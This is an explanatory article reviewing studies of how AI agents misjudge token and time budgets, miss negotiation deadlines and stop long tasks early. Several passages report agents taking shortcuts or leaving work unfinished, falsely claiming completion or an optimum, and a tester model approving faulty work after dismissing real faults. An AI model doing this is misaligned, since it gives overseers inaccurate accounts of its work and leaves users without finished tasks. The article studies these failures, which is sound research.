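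The study tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, mostly with little or no extended reasoning. Three of the four environments had token budgets: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, a set of questions that need several searches; and SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. The fourth, Warehouse, simulates an electronics distributor's supply chain, with separate limits on money, weeks and storage space.

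In all twenty pairings of model and environment, the models' underestimates of the resources they still needed outnumbered their overestimates. The imbalance held at every stage of the runs. Gemini and Qwen leaned furthest toward underestimating, while Sonnet and Opus came closest to an even split.

The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this figure fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of the delay is reasonable, since a run that will fail may look like an ordinary one for a long time. Later estimates were not reliably better than earlier ones. When Lin and colleagues counted every turn rather than just the first, Gemini's feasibility score on Sokoban rose by 21.9 points, but Qwen's score on SWE-bench fell by 12.5 points.

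Models that did better at a task did not always give better estimates. On Search-R1, Opus solved 75.8% of the questions and Sonnet 71.1%, but Sonnet's intervals contained the true value 36.5% of the time and Opus's only 23.1%. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation, although they describe estimation as interval accuracy in one place and as feasibility judgements in another. The correlation can rest on at most fifteen pairings, because Warehouse has no success rate. With so few points, the true relationship could be anywhere from absent to strong.

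### Training estimators and stopping hopeless runs

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates on a simpler version of Sokoban. Before training, it judged feasibility correctly in 25.5% of cases, on a test set where random guessing would score 50%. After supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples with correct answers, it reached about 90%. They conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only the right answer format. Format could explain the rise to 50%, but the remaining 40 points could equally come from something the model learned from the examples.

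Interval estimates improved less. On Sokoban, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised the share of intervals that contained the true cost from 10.5% to 47%, and the median error of the interval's midpoint was still 28%. The same model reached 56.7% on Search-R1 and 78.5% on Warehouse, but 0% on SWE-bench. Training on very wide intervals raised the Sokoban share to around 90% or more, but typical midpoint errors were about 170%. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage failed, and in some runs the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. Trained estimators kept only 17% to 36% of their score when Lin and colleagues moved them to a different task.

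The untrained models' warnings were already useful. If a harness had ended each recorded run the first time the model answered "impossible", it would have saved between 28% (with Opus) and 64% (with GPT-5.2) of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings ranged from 42% to 91% on Warehouse, where the researchers had set the targets so that half the runs would fail, and from 7% to 51% on SWE-bench. On Search-R1, most models saved almost nothing because the runs ended before any warning. These figures cover only the tokens in the recorded runs, and a live system would also use tokens to produce the estimates.

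Lin and colleagues describe agents as continuing to spend on tasks that are unlikely to succeed, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The agents made the original runs without a budget constraint, and the warnings came later, when the runs were replayed. The study documents late warnings well, but it did not observe agents predicting failure under a budget and continuing anyway.

### Why forecasts of minutes err the other way

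Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found the opposite bias. They asked their three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, then had the agents do the tasks in separate sessions with no time limit. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median actual runtime | Typical error factor | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 6 minutes | 3.8 | about 3 times too high |
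| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 10 minutes | 2.9 | about 1.4 times too high |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 13 minutes | 2.6 | about 1.3 times too high |

The obvious difference between AgentTime and BAGEN is that AgentTime measures time rather than tokens. An agent can underestimate its tokens and overestimate its minutes in the same forecast if it thinks it writes more slowly than it does. Suppose a task needs 30,000 tokens and the agent expects 20,000. At 80 tokens per second, roughly Fable's speed in AgentTime, the writing takes a little over 6 minutes. If the agent assumes 20 tokens per second, it will forecast about 17 minutes for the 20,000 tokens it expects.

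There is some evidence that models overestimate how long tasks will take them. The models Garikaparthi tested forecast the duration of each task before doing it, and the median forecast was 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Both often gave times that would be reasonable for a person doing the task. In an early AgentTime study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast that rebuilding programs would take them an average of 99 and 72 minutes, respectively, but it took them 85 and 17.5 minutes. Opus's average was close only because its forecasts, which hardly varied with the length of the task, happened to match its slower pace.

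But the unit cannot fully explain the optimism, because the models were also too optimistic in Warehouse, which has no token budget. In Garikaparthi's study, the two small open models usually forecast too few seconds, and GPT-4o forecast too little time for three of its four ten-minute runs.

Differences between the tasks explain less. If agents gave a stock answer whatever the task, they would overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. One of Garikaparthi's small models did this, forecasting 1.79 times the true time for easy tasks and 0.39 times for very hard ones. But the main AgentTime forecasts rose almost in proportion to runtime, so their bias was not confined to short tasks. BAGEN's puzzles and searches were mostly short, so stock answers should have been overestimates, but the models underestimated them.

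Models seem able to identify roughly which tasks take longer. When Garikaparthi asked them to pick the slower of two randomly chosen tasks, they were nearly always right. Their accuracy fell to between 46% and 58% on 26 pairs selected to be misleading. GPT-5 was right on only 2 of 11 pairs in which the harder-looking task was faster, but in some of those pairs the task times differed by less than a second.

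The method probably matters more. BAGEN asks how much the agent needs to finish successfully, then compares the answer with what the run actually used. Many of the runs failed, and a failed run may use a great deal on dead ends and repairs. A model that wrongly expects success will therefore also underestimate what the run will use. The format may push estimates down further, because a model that expects to exceed the budget has to answer "impossible" rather than give a high number. AgentTime stated no budget. But the format cannot explain all of the optimism either, since Lin and colleagues also found it in a pilot study that asked for a single figure, including at the very start of a task.

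Reasoning effort does not help reconcile the two studies. More reasoning makes a run longer, and models tend not to allow for the extra time. In Garikaparthi's tests, GPT-5's median overestimate fell from 7.8 times at the lowest effort to 3.8 times at the highest, mainly because the runs took longer. AgentTime ran its agents at maximum effort, which should have pushed their forecasts towards underestimates.

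The most likely explanation is that agents expect the work to go more smoothly than it does but underestimate how fast they work. Nobody has confirmed both errors in the same set of runs, and the two studies used different models. To test this directly, researchers could ask the same agents to estimate both tokens and minutes for the same tasks, and tell half of them their generation speed.

### What each error would look like

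An agent that misjudges how much time it has used also misjudges how much it has left. As described earlier, an agent that overestimates the time used looks impatient, and one that underestimates it looks too patient. Misjudging the remaining work has separate effects.

| Error | Likely behaviour | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating the time still needed | Passes over a long job that would have fitted | Impatience |
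| Underestimating the tokens still needed | Spends freely early on, or persists with a hopeless task | Indifference to later steps, or stubbornness |

The forecast errors in AgentTime could therefore make an agent look short-sighted. An agent with eight hours left has time for a three-hour experiment. With Sol's average bias, it would expect the experiment to take nine hours and skip it. With Fable's, it would expect about four hours and still have time to run it. This assumes that the bias for whole tasks also applies to single jobs within them, which the study did not test.

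BAGEN mostly finds the opposite error, in which agents underestimate the resources they still need. This should make further work more attractive to an agent, so it could make an impatient agent look patient. It could also produce one kind of short-sightedness, in which an agent uses too much of its budget on the first part of a task because it expects the rest to need little.

All of these patterns depend on the agent acting on estimates like the ones it gives when asked. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, but when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told it how long to work, its running time was typically within a factor of 1.18 of the request. It did not need an accurate forecast because it could check a clock as it worked.

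## Missed deadlines in negotiation experiments

Many agents are told a deadline at the start but have no clock to check. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a 2026 experiment by another group that gave pairs of agents a few minutes to agree on a job offer. When the agents were told the deadline only once, nearly all pairs using OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest were still bargaining when time ran out.

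### A job offer against the clock

One agent plays a personnel manager and the other a job candidate. They have to settle seven issues: salary, start date, location, holiday, training budget, the date of the first salary review and the start of insurance. Each agent has a private table of points for every possible outcome. Each also has a fallback worth 4,500 points. The manager can hire another willing candidate, and the candidate can take another job offer.

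The two sides have opposed interests on some issues, but both can gain by trading concessions on others. The candidate gains 4,000 points from getting ten days of holiday instead of none, while the manager loses only 1,200. An early start date is worth 4,000 points to the manager and loses the candidate 1,200. If they trade these two concessions, each side gains 2,800 points overall. Both prefer the largest training budget available.

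The pairs had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. To imitate a spoken conversation, the researchers deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words per minute, and told the agents this rate. The clock also ran while a model composed its reply. GPT-5.1-chat-latest wrote about 93 words per message, which took 37 seconds at that rate, so a pair had time for perhaps six to nine messages. An agent could estimate the elapsed time from the length of the conversation by counting 0.4 seconds per word and adding some time for composing replies.

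In the control condition, the prompt stated the limit once. In the other main condition, every incoming message began with the time remaining, such as "137 seconds left". The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each limit in each condition.

| Time limit | Deals when the limit was stated once | Deals when each turn showed the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0 | 8 |
| 300 seconds | 1 | 33 |
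| 360 seconds | 11 | 56 |
| All | 12 of 300 | 97 of 300 |

The countdown seems to have changed what the agents accepted more than what they offered. With or without it, the last offer averaged about 19,500 points for the two sides combined, more than twice the combined value of their fallbacks. But across 4,195 offers, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the countdown, after adjusting for the time limit and the generosity of the offer. Because the average combines both sides' points, it may hide some concessions in how they were split.

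### The same model under a turn limit

Pairs of GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. They closed 99% of negotiations when the limit was five, seven or nine messages in total, 98% when it was six, and 100% when it was eight. No pair ran out of turns. In the five negotiations that failed, an agent deliberately took its fallback with turns left.

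This makes weak bargaining skill an unlikely explanation for the missed deadlines. The issues, points and fallbacks were the same as before. The timed pairs also had enough chances to agree. Those told the deadline once averaged 6.7 messages, and five had been enough under the turn limit.

The researchers nevertheless call the comparison a "diagnostic contrast" and not a matched counterfactual, because the turn limit changes more than the unit. An agent with five turns doesn't have to estimate elapsed time, and a long message uses no more of its limit than a short one. Under the clock, every extra sentence leaves less time for the reply. The turn limit also allows different strategies. For example, an agent can work out that its next message is the last one and make a final offer. The gap between 4% and 99% therefore doesn't measure the share of deals lost to poor time estimation. Some of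 it may come from these other differences, or from agents that had stopped attending to a deadline they could have tracked.

In a rerun that added no time for speech, nearly every pair reached a deal when the limit was 120 seconds or more, whether or not it saw a countdown. Pairs that were told the deadline only once closed 83% of negotiations in 60 seconds, but only 1% in 30 seconds. With a countdown, 84% of pairs reached a deal in 30 seconds, so the agents could hurry when reminded of the time. Without one, they seem to have needed a certain amount of conversation to reach a deal, and met the deadline only when that conversation happened to fit.

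### Urgency, repetition and tracking

The countdown shows agents how much time is left, but it also reminds them of the deadline at every turn. To separate these effects, another condition replaced the countdown with a fixed message in every turn, which said that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency, but gave no number. Pairs that received this message closed more deals than pairs with the countdown, and both groups closed more than the control pairs. The message's advantage over the countdown was statistically significant at the 360-second limit and across all time limits combined.

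Two further tests, on three OpenAI models, used other ways to help agents track time. One repeated the total time limit at every turn but did not give the time remaining. The other instructed agents to estimate the number of words exchanged so far, convert it to seconds at the stated speech rate, subtract the result from the limit, and choose a strategy based on the time left. Each test included new control and countdown conditions, with 300 negotiations per model and condition.

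| Model | Addition tested | Deals with limit stated once | Deals with the addition | Deals with countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Total limit repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Instruction to track time | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Total limit repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction to track time | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | Total limit repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
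| GPT-5-mini | Instruction to track time | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Only comparisons within a row are reliable, because OpenAI can change the model behind the name GPT-5.1-chat-latest. Its closure rate with a countdown was 32.3% in the original experiment but about 23% in these later batches.

Repeating the total had a small effect at best. For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, it closed about a fifth of the gap between the control and the countdown. This suggests that the time remaining mattered, beyond the mention of a deadline. But the repeated total is an imperfect placebo control, because an agent that reads "300 seconds" at every turn might think it still has 300 seconds left. The reminder would then mislead the agent as well as emphasize the deadline.

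The tracking instruction's effect differed widely across the three models. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with it than with the exact countdown. GPT-4.1 gained a little less than half as much from it as from the countdown. GPT-5-mini closed six fewer deals in 300 than its control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that telling GPT-5-mini to track time actually hurt its performance comes from a rerun without the speech charge. In that rerun, control pairs closed 98%, 98% and 95% of negotiations at the three limits, while pairs told to track time closed 21%, 52% and 60%.

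Part of the difference between models may arise because the formula converts words to seconds but leaves out the time a model spends thinking. In the original control runs, GPT-5.1-chat-latest exchanged about 627 words per negotiation, or 251 seconds of speech, under limits that averaged 300 seconds, so the formula would have tracked its time fairly well. GPT-5-mini exchanged only 378 words, or 151 seconds of speech, and spent much of the rest reasoning. The formula would have shown about half its time remaining when the deadline arrived. This cannot fully explain the rerun, where speech took no time. The extra calculation may have used up time or disrupted the bargaining, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

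### How far the result extends

The researchers repeated the main comparison with other models and reasoning settings, for ten configurations in all. The countdown raised the closure rate in nine and left it at zero in the tenth. Only five of the ten differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Configuration | Limit stated once | Countdown | Messages per negotiation, limit stated once | Significant |
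|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 3.7% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0% | 3.0% | 1.9 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 | No |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 0% | 1.3% | 3.2 | No |
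| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2.9 | No |

Two of the five significant differences are rises from zero to less than 4%, so the evidence for a sizeable effect comes from three OpenAI models. In the bottom six rows, where closure rates are low, no pair averaged more than 3.3 messages, which is hardly enough for two agents to settle seven issues, however well they know the time.

The causes of this shortage varied. Qwen3-8B produced about 2,500 tokens of reasoning before each message, and GPT-5 about 1,800. The researchers do not treat either model's results as a clean test of time awareness. GPT-5.1 reasoned very little but wrote 216 words per message, which took 86 seconds to speak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote long messages, of up to 208 words. The researchers suspect that it lacked the skill to close these deals, but its message length is at least as plausible an explanation.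 Testing it with a turn limit would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but they report turn-limited results only for GPT-5.1-chat-latest.

Qwen3-8B pairs without reasoning exchanged plenty of messages and often reached deals, but the countdown made no overall difference. The researchers could not explain this.

The study included a second, harder negotiation, in which the head of a games start-up hires an animator and the two sides must settle eight issues. At limits of 360 to 480 seconds, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed between 3% and 5% of these negotiations with the countdown and none without it. This is consistent with the first negotiation, but there were too few deals to add much evidence. All the models in the study date from 2025, and the negotiations lasted minutes, so the figures are a poor guide to how current agents handle a ten-hour run.

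### Too patient, or blind to the coming loss

An agent that turns down a reasonable offer and then runs out of time could look too patient, as if it would wait indefinitely for better terms. It could also look short-sighted, because it pursues a small gain in the current exchange and ignores the much larger loss about to follow.

Suppose an agent has an offer worth 8,000 points and expects to get 9,000 if it bargains for one more exchange. If time runs out first, it gets its fallback of 4,500. With a probability *q* of running out, and a discount factor γ per exchange, holding out is worth

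γ × [(1 − q) × 9,000 + q × 4,500]

A fully patient agent should hold out if *q* is below about 22% and accept otherwise. An agent with γ below about 0.89 should accept even if it sees no risk. Holding out is therefore some evidence against steep impatience, at least over one exchange.

Missing the deadline is not evidence of excessive patience, because a deal that never happens has no value even to a fully patient agent. If the agent knew that it had a 50% chance of running out of time, the next exchange would be worth 6,750 points to it before discounting. To prefer that to 8,000 points now, it would need a γ of about 1.19, well above full patience. A much simpler explanation is that the agent underestimated the risk or overestimated what the other side would concede, though we could not tell which from the log.

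In another bargaining experiment, reported in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) varied patience directly by assigning each agent a discount factor in the prompt. Pairs of agents bargained over a supply contract, with a limit of ten rounds and no payoff if they failed to agree. When both agents had a discount factor of 0.9, they took an average of 3.39 rounds and agreed 98.0% of the time. When the buyer's was 0.4, they took 2.63 rounds and agreed 99.3% of the time. More stated patience made the agents bargain for longer but only slightly lowered the agreement rate. This is only indirect evidence about the timed negotiations, because the discount factor was an instruction rather than the model's own preference, and most pairs finished so early that the limit hardly mattered.

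Patience may make an agent more likely to miss a deal when it does not know how many rounds remain. Wittbrodt (2025), in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, models a bargainer who cannot tell which round it is in. The other side knows the round, and can offer an even split or keep three quarters for itself. A bargainer who knew it was the last round would accept either offer. One who does not know may sensibly reject the smaller share in the hope of a fairer offer later. In one of the model's equilibria, the two sides sometimes fail to agree, and they fail more often the more patient they are, because they seem to lose less by waiting. With two rounds, the model's conditions imply a failure rate of about 2% at a discount factor of 0.6 and about 7% at full patience.

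In this model, the bargainer fails only when it is both too patient and unable to see the loss. An impatient bargainer would take the first offer, and a patient one with a clock would take the last. However, the model's bargainer forgets every earlier round, while the agents in the job negotiation could see the whole conversation. Neither of those agents had a clock in the control condition, so neither could exploit the other's confusion.

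Some missed deadlines may not involve any mistake about the time. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993) models a negotiation in which each offer reaches the other side after a random delay. Rational players stall at first, reject offers later, and sometimes miss the deadline. The job negotiation has a similar uncertainty, because an agent with 50 seconds left cannot know how long the other side's next message will be. People miss visible deadlines as well. When pairs of students divided a salary budget in a laboratory experiment, 4.5% failed to agree within ten minutes and 31.4% failed within 90 seconds. The job negotiation had no human participants, so we cannot tell whether the agents did worse than people would have with the same clock.

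The countdown results suggest that the agents lost at least some deals because they didn't know how much time was left, rather than because they preferred to wait. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed eight times as many deals when it saw the remaining time at each turn, even though the payoffs were the same. A fixed preference for waiting would not explain that increase. But the researchers did not vary the penalty for missing the deadline or ask the agents how much time they thought was left, so the agents may have had a wrong estimate or none at all.

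Agents given the exact countdown did worse than agents given a vague line about urgency, so not knowing the time left cannot be the whole problem. The researchers conclude that agents can know how much time is left and still fail to use it in their bargaining strategy, where it could lead them to concede more or accept a good-enough offer. The results of the tracking instruction fit this account, at least for GPT-5.1-chat-latest. The instruction had the agent estimate the time left and base its strategy on that estimate. Although the estimate was rough, the agent did better with it than with the true figure.

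However, the urgency line is also an order, so an agent may hurry to obey it without having registered any time pressure. The line may also have filled a gap in the original prompt. The sentence that set the deadline gave the agents a number of seconds to reach a deal, but not what they would receive if they failed. The 4,500 points were tied to a decision to walk away. An agent could have known exactly how many seconds remained without knowing that it would lose anything by running out of time, and a countdown would not have corrected that.

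## Stopping early with budget left

The negotiating agents ran out of time before they could agree. On longer tasks, many agents instead end the run with hours left. An agent can stop early because it believes its budget is running out or, in a completion stop, because it believes the work is finished.

### A shortage of room that did not exist

The best-documented case of the first belief involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the company adapted its coding agent, Devin, to the model. As Sonnet 4.5 approached the limit of its context window, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed the window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety" and found that the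 model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

Instructions helped only partly. A prompt at the start of the conversation was not enough, so the developers added reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. But the model behaved normally once they enabled a trial version with a million-token window, while still capping its use at 200,000 tokens.

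This change made the agent's token budget look larger without changing what it stood to gain from finishing the task. An agent that cared little about later results would have had no reason to behave differently, so the outcome suggests that this agent stopped early because of what it believed about its remaining budget. But the new belief was also wrong, because the model had up to 800,000 fewer tokens than the window implied. A cleaner test would have given it the true figure. The result also fits a model that knew how many tokens it had left but tended to wrap up whenever that number got small, since a larger window would keep the number large. The evidence is a developer's observation, and Cognition published no error sizes, session counts or rates of unfinished work.

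The underestimates are surprising because Sonnet 4.5 received a running token count from Anthropic's platform. At launch, Anthropic wrote that this tracking "helps prevent premature task abandonment", but Cognition saw nearly the opposite. Cognition did not explain where the wrong figures came from.

An Anthropic engineer later reported the same behaviour in a post on harnesses for building whole applications. Summarising the older conversation was not enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 working, so the harness had to clear the context window completely and start a new agent with written notes from the previous one. Summarising frees space in the window, so an agent that tracked that space correctly should have kept working. Sonnet 4.5 may have been reacting to signs of a long session instead, or its count may not have reflected the freed space.

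The engineer found that the next model, Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the behaviour. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that it was gone with Opus 4.5 in the same harness. Later models still show it, though. In very long sessions, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that 2026 model occasionally proposes a new session, offers to hand over, or trims its own work. A visible countdown of remaining tokens is the most common trigger, so the guide advises developers to hide the count or add a line saying that ample room remains. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers current models, still warns that Claude may wrap up work as it nears the context limit. None of these pages reports how often this happens.

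If an agent has an accurate countdown and still stops with plenty of budget left, it is overreacting to the correct number, so a better counter would not help.

### Agents that take the work to be finished

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 research and engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each task gives the agent a working but poorly performing program to improve. In one task, the original routine took about 750 milliseconds to run. Claude Opus 4.6 cut this to 18 milliseconds in 44 rounds of editing and measuring, over about 40 minutes. Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and stopped early.

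Xu and colleagues blame a lack of time awareness both for such early exits and for cases where agents kept working until time ran out and never submitted anything. The agents' own messages suggest a different cause for the early exits.

Zheng and colleagues analysed 665 AutoLab runs by seven models. The agent chose to end 65.6% of the runs, at a median of 32% of the time budget. Of the final messages in these runs, 86.7% claimed completion and 3.4% mentioned time. The agent checked a clock in only 10.1% of all runs. An agent can act on a belief it never writes down, but if most of these agents had stopped because they believed time was short, more of them would probably have mentioned time or checked a clock. Most of them may have had no good estimate of the time, but that would not explain why they stopped.

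The researchers also studied 1,517 runs by nine mostly newer models on FrontierSWE, a public set of software-engineering tasks with a 20-hour limit. Of these runs, 77.4% ended early, at a median of 53% of the time limit. FrontierSWE does not record why a run ended, so in some cases the model may not have chosen to stop. But nearly all the early endings came shortly after a graded submission.

Agents may stop after submitting because they judge the work finished or merely out of habit. Evidence from AutoLab favours judgement, at least in part. Some submissions carried notes that sounded like wrapping up, and 31.2% of these preceded a stop within the next 2.5% of the budget, compared with 4.6% of other submissions. Some agents therefore seem to decide to finish before making their last submission, rather than stopping because they submitted.

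Second, the agents' closing claims are somewhat informative. About a quarter of the agents that stopped claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. Another run of the same model on the same task later overtook 24% of these runs, compared with 46% of those that made other claims of completion. A pure habit of stopping would not produce that difference. The claims are still unreliable, since at least 24% of the agents that thought no further progress was possible were wrong.

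Other evidence suggests that agents judge their own work too kindly, which could lead them to stop early even if they are patient and track time accurately. The engineer at Anthropic asked an agent running Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games. The result looked plausible, but the game characters did not respond to the controls. When the engineer first used Claude as a separate tester, it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer had to revise the tester's instructions several times before it was strict enough to be useful.

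### Stops that nobody decided on

About 11% of the AutoLab exits that Zheng and colleagues counted as the agent's choice were not really decisions to stop. In some, the agent announced its next step without calling a tool, so the harness ended the run. In others, it wrote a tool call as ordinary text or waited for approval from an absent user. Other runs of the same model overtook these runs 66% of the time.

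Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes similar behaviour in a newer model, which sometimes says what it would do next instead of doing it, or asks permission for a step that the user has already requested. The guide offers a prompt to reduce this. Much of the prompt's effect comes from its opening sentence, which tells the model that it is working alone and that the user is not watching. This suggests a third false belief, that the user is present and can reply. An agent that stops because it expects the user to reply "go ahead" has not given up on later results, even though the log shows a run that ended with most of its time unused.

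### What the unused time was worth

An early stop is a mistake only if more work would have been worth its cost. Zheng and colleagues set out a simple model of this choice. Let *B* be the best score so far and *R* a reference level for the task, such as a score that other runs reach. The gap between them, *g* = *R* − *B*, is the run's headroom. At each step there is a probability π of a new best score, and the expected size of the improvement, μ(*g*), grows with the headroom. If another step costs *c*, the expected net gain from taking it is

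π × μ(g) − c

Suppose the chance of a new best, π, is 10% and the expected improvement is 14 points. One more step then adds 1.4 points on average, so the agent should continue if *c* is below 1.4. π may fall the longer a run goes without improving, but a large headroom can make up for that. If nobody has another use for the remaining time, *c* is zero. Continuing then cannot lower the final result, because both benchmarks keep the best submission.

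In ordinary use, *c* is not zero, because further work costs the customer money. An agent that learned to save money could stop early for that reason and again look impatient, even though it gives full weight to later results.

The records do not fit either kind of careful weighing. To hold difficulty and ability constant, the researchers compared runs of the same model on the same task after the same amount of time. Over the next tenth of the budget, a run that was 10 points behind the others gained about 2.4 points more than they did on AutoLab, and 3.0 more on FrontierSWE. An agent that weighed those gains, even at a steep discount, should have been less willing to quit when behind. But once the researchers accounted for recent submissions, the current score did not predict stopping. The agents may not have known how much they could still improve, since they could not see what other runs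 achieved.

To estimate what the agents gave up by stopping early, Zheng and colleagues compared each run that ended early with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment but kept going. By the deadline, the continuing runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. This is a good comparison, but it may overstate the loss, because the runs that continued may have had more promising ideas to pursue.

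The researchers also simulated a harness that starts a fresh run whenever the agent quits and keeps the best result. To do this, they joined recorded runs of the same model on the same task, cutting the second off when the original budget ran out. This raised scores by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. The total budget was unchanged, but the agents used roughly an additional quarter of it on AutoLab and an additional fifth on FrontierSWE. These gains do not show what a stopped agent would have achieved by continuing, because a fresh attempt has its own chance of doing well.

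Adding a rule that restarted a run after a fifth of the budget had passed without a new best score lowered results by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE, compared with restarting only when the agent quit. The extra restarts threw away partial work, often in runs that still could have improved a lot.

### How early stopping changes rankings

A score at a fixed deadline depends on both how well an agent works and how long it chooses to work. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by taking each model's gain after the first 5% of the budget and dividing it first by the time allotted, then by the time the agent spent working. The figures below are points per full task budget on AutoLab.

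| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Median share of budget used | Gain per budget allotted (rank) | Gain per budget worked (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
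| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

The two models that quit earliest, Gemini and GPT-5.5, rank last when judged by the time allotted but first when judged by the time they worked. Their lead by time worked is partly an artefact, because improvements come faster near the start and models that leave early skip the slow part. But between 5% and 20% of the budget, while most runs were still going, Gemini ranked first among all seven models and GPT-5.5 third. Weak ability therefore does not explain their low scores at the deadline. In the simulation with restarts, GPT-5.5 gained 13.4 points and Gemini 7.3.

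Early exits also distort charts that plot scores against time. On AutoLab, progress slowed sharply in the later part of the budget, and about 28% of the slowdown came from runs that had already ended. Someone reading the average curve could mistake these exits for agents running out of ideas.

### Harnesses that do not let agents leave

Developers noticed early stopping well before these benchmarks. *PaperBench* (2025), by Starace and colleagues at OpenAI, asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch within 12 hours. Most of the models often stopped early, claiming to be done or stuck. The researchers then tried a second scaffold that removed the option to end the run and told the model to take one small step at a time.

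With this scaffold, OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini from 2.6% to 8.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been less prone to leaving early, fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. The scaffold changed the instructions as well as the option to exit, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of o1's gain came from staying longer. Claude's drop suggests that the instructions mattered, and the researchers suspected that they suited OpenAI's models better. Tripling the limit to 36 hours raised o1 only to 26.0%.

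A test by Xu and colleagues has a similar problem. On 25 AutoLab tasks, they used a different harness with a prompt that told agents not to submit at the first success and to keep optimising. Compared with the standard harness, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.20 for MiMo-V2.5 and by 0.13 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The score fell by 0.03 for GPT-5.4, which the researchers had described as held back by early stopping. Either the prompt did not keep GPT-5.4 working, or the extra work did not help it. The researchers favour the second explanation, arguing that a model that solves problems well in one pass gains little from trial and error. If so, early stopping lowered GPT-5.4's score less than their main account implies.

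Zheng and colleagues mention two other cases. Another team's harness pushed agents to continue after they had declared completion, and scores rose by 7% to 25%, but in only three selected runs. The other case is EdgeBench, a benchmark that doesn't let agents stop early. In its average curves for runs of up to 12 hours, 31% to 43% of the models' gains between hours two and twelve came after hour six. So agents can make good use of late hours when they can't stop. But EdgeBench has no comparison group that was free to stop, so it doesn't measure how much agents lose by stopping early either.

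### Asking an agent to work for a set time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko instead added a line to each AgentTime task asking the agent to work for "a full" period of a stated length. Each agent attempted each task at three lengths, usually a factor of four apart. The agents could check the time and were free to stop early. The researchers counted a run as on time if its length was within 5% of the request.

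| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical error factor | Increase in running time when the request grew 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable overran 79% of the shortest time requests, typically taking 1.8 times as long as asked, and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after 30% of the requested time. Impatience would not explain the overruns. A simpler explanation is that Fable worked for about as long as it thought the task needed. It kept much closer to the requested time on open-ended work, such as optimising a program, where an agent can always find something else to improve.

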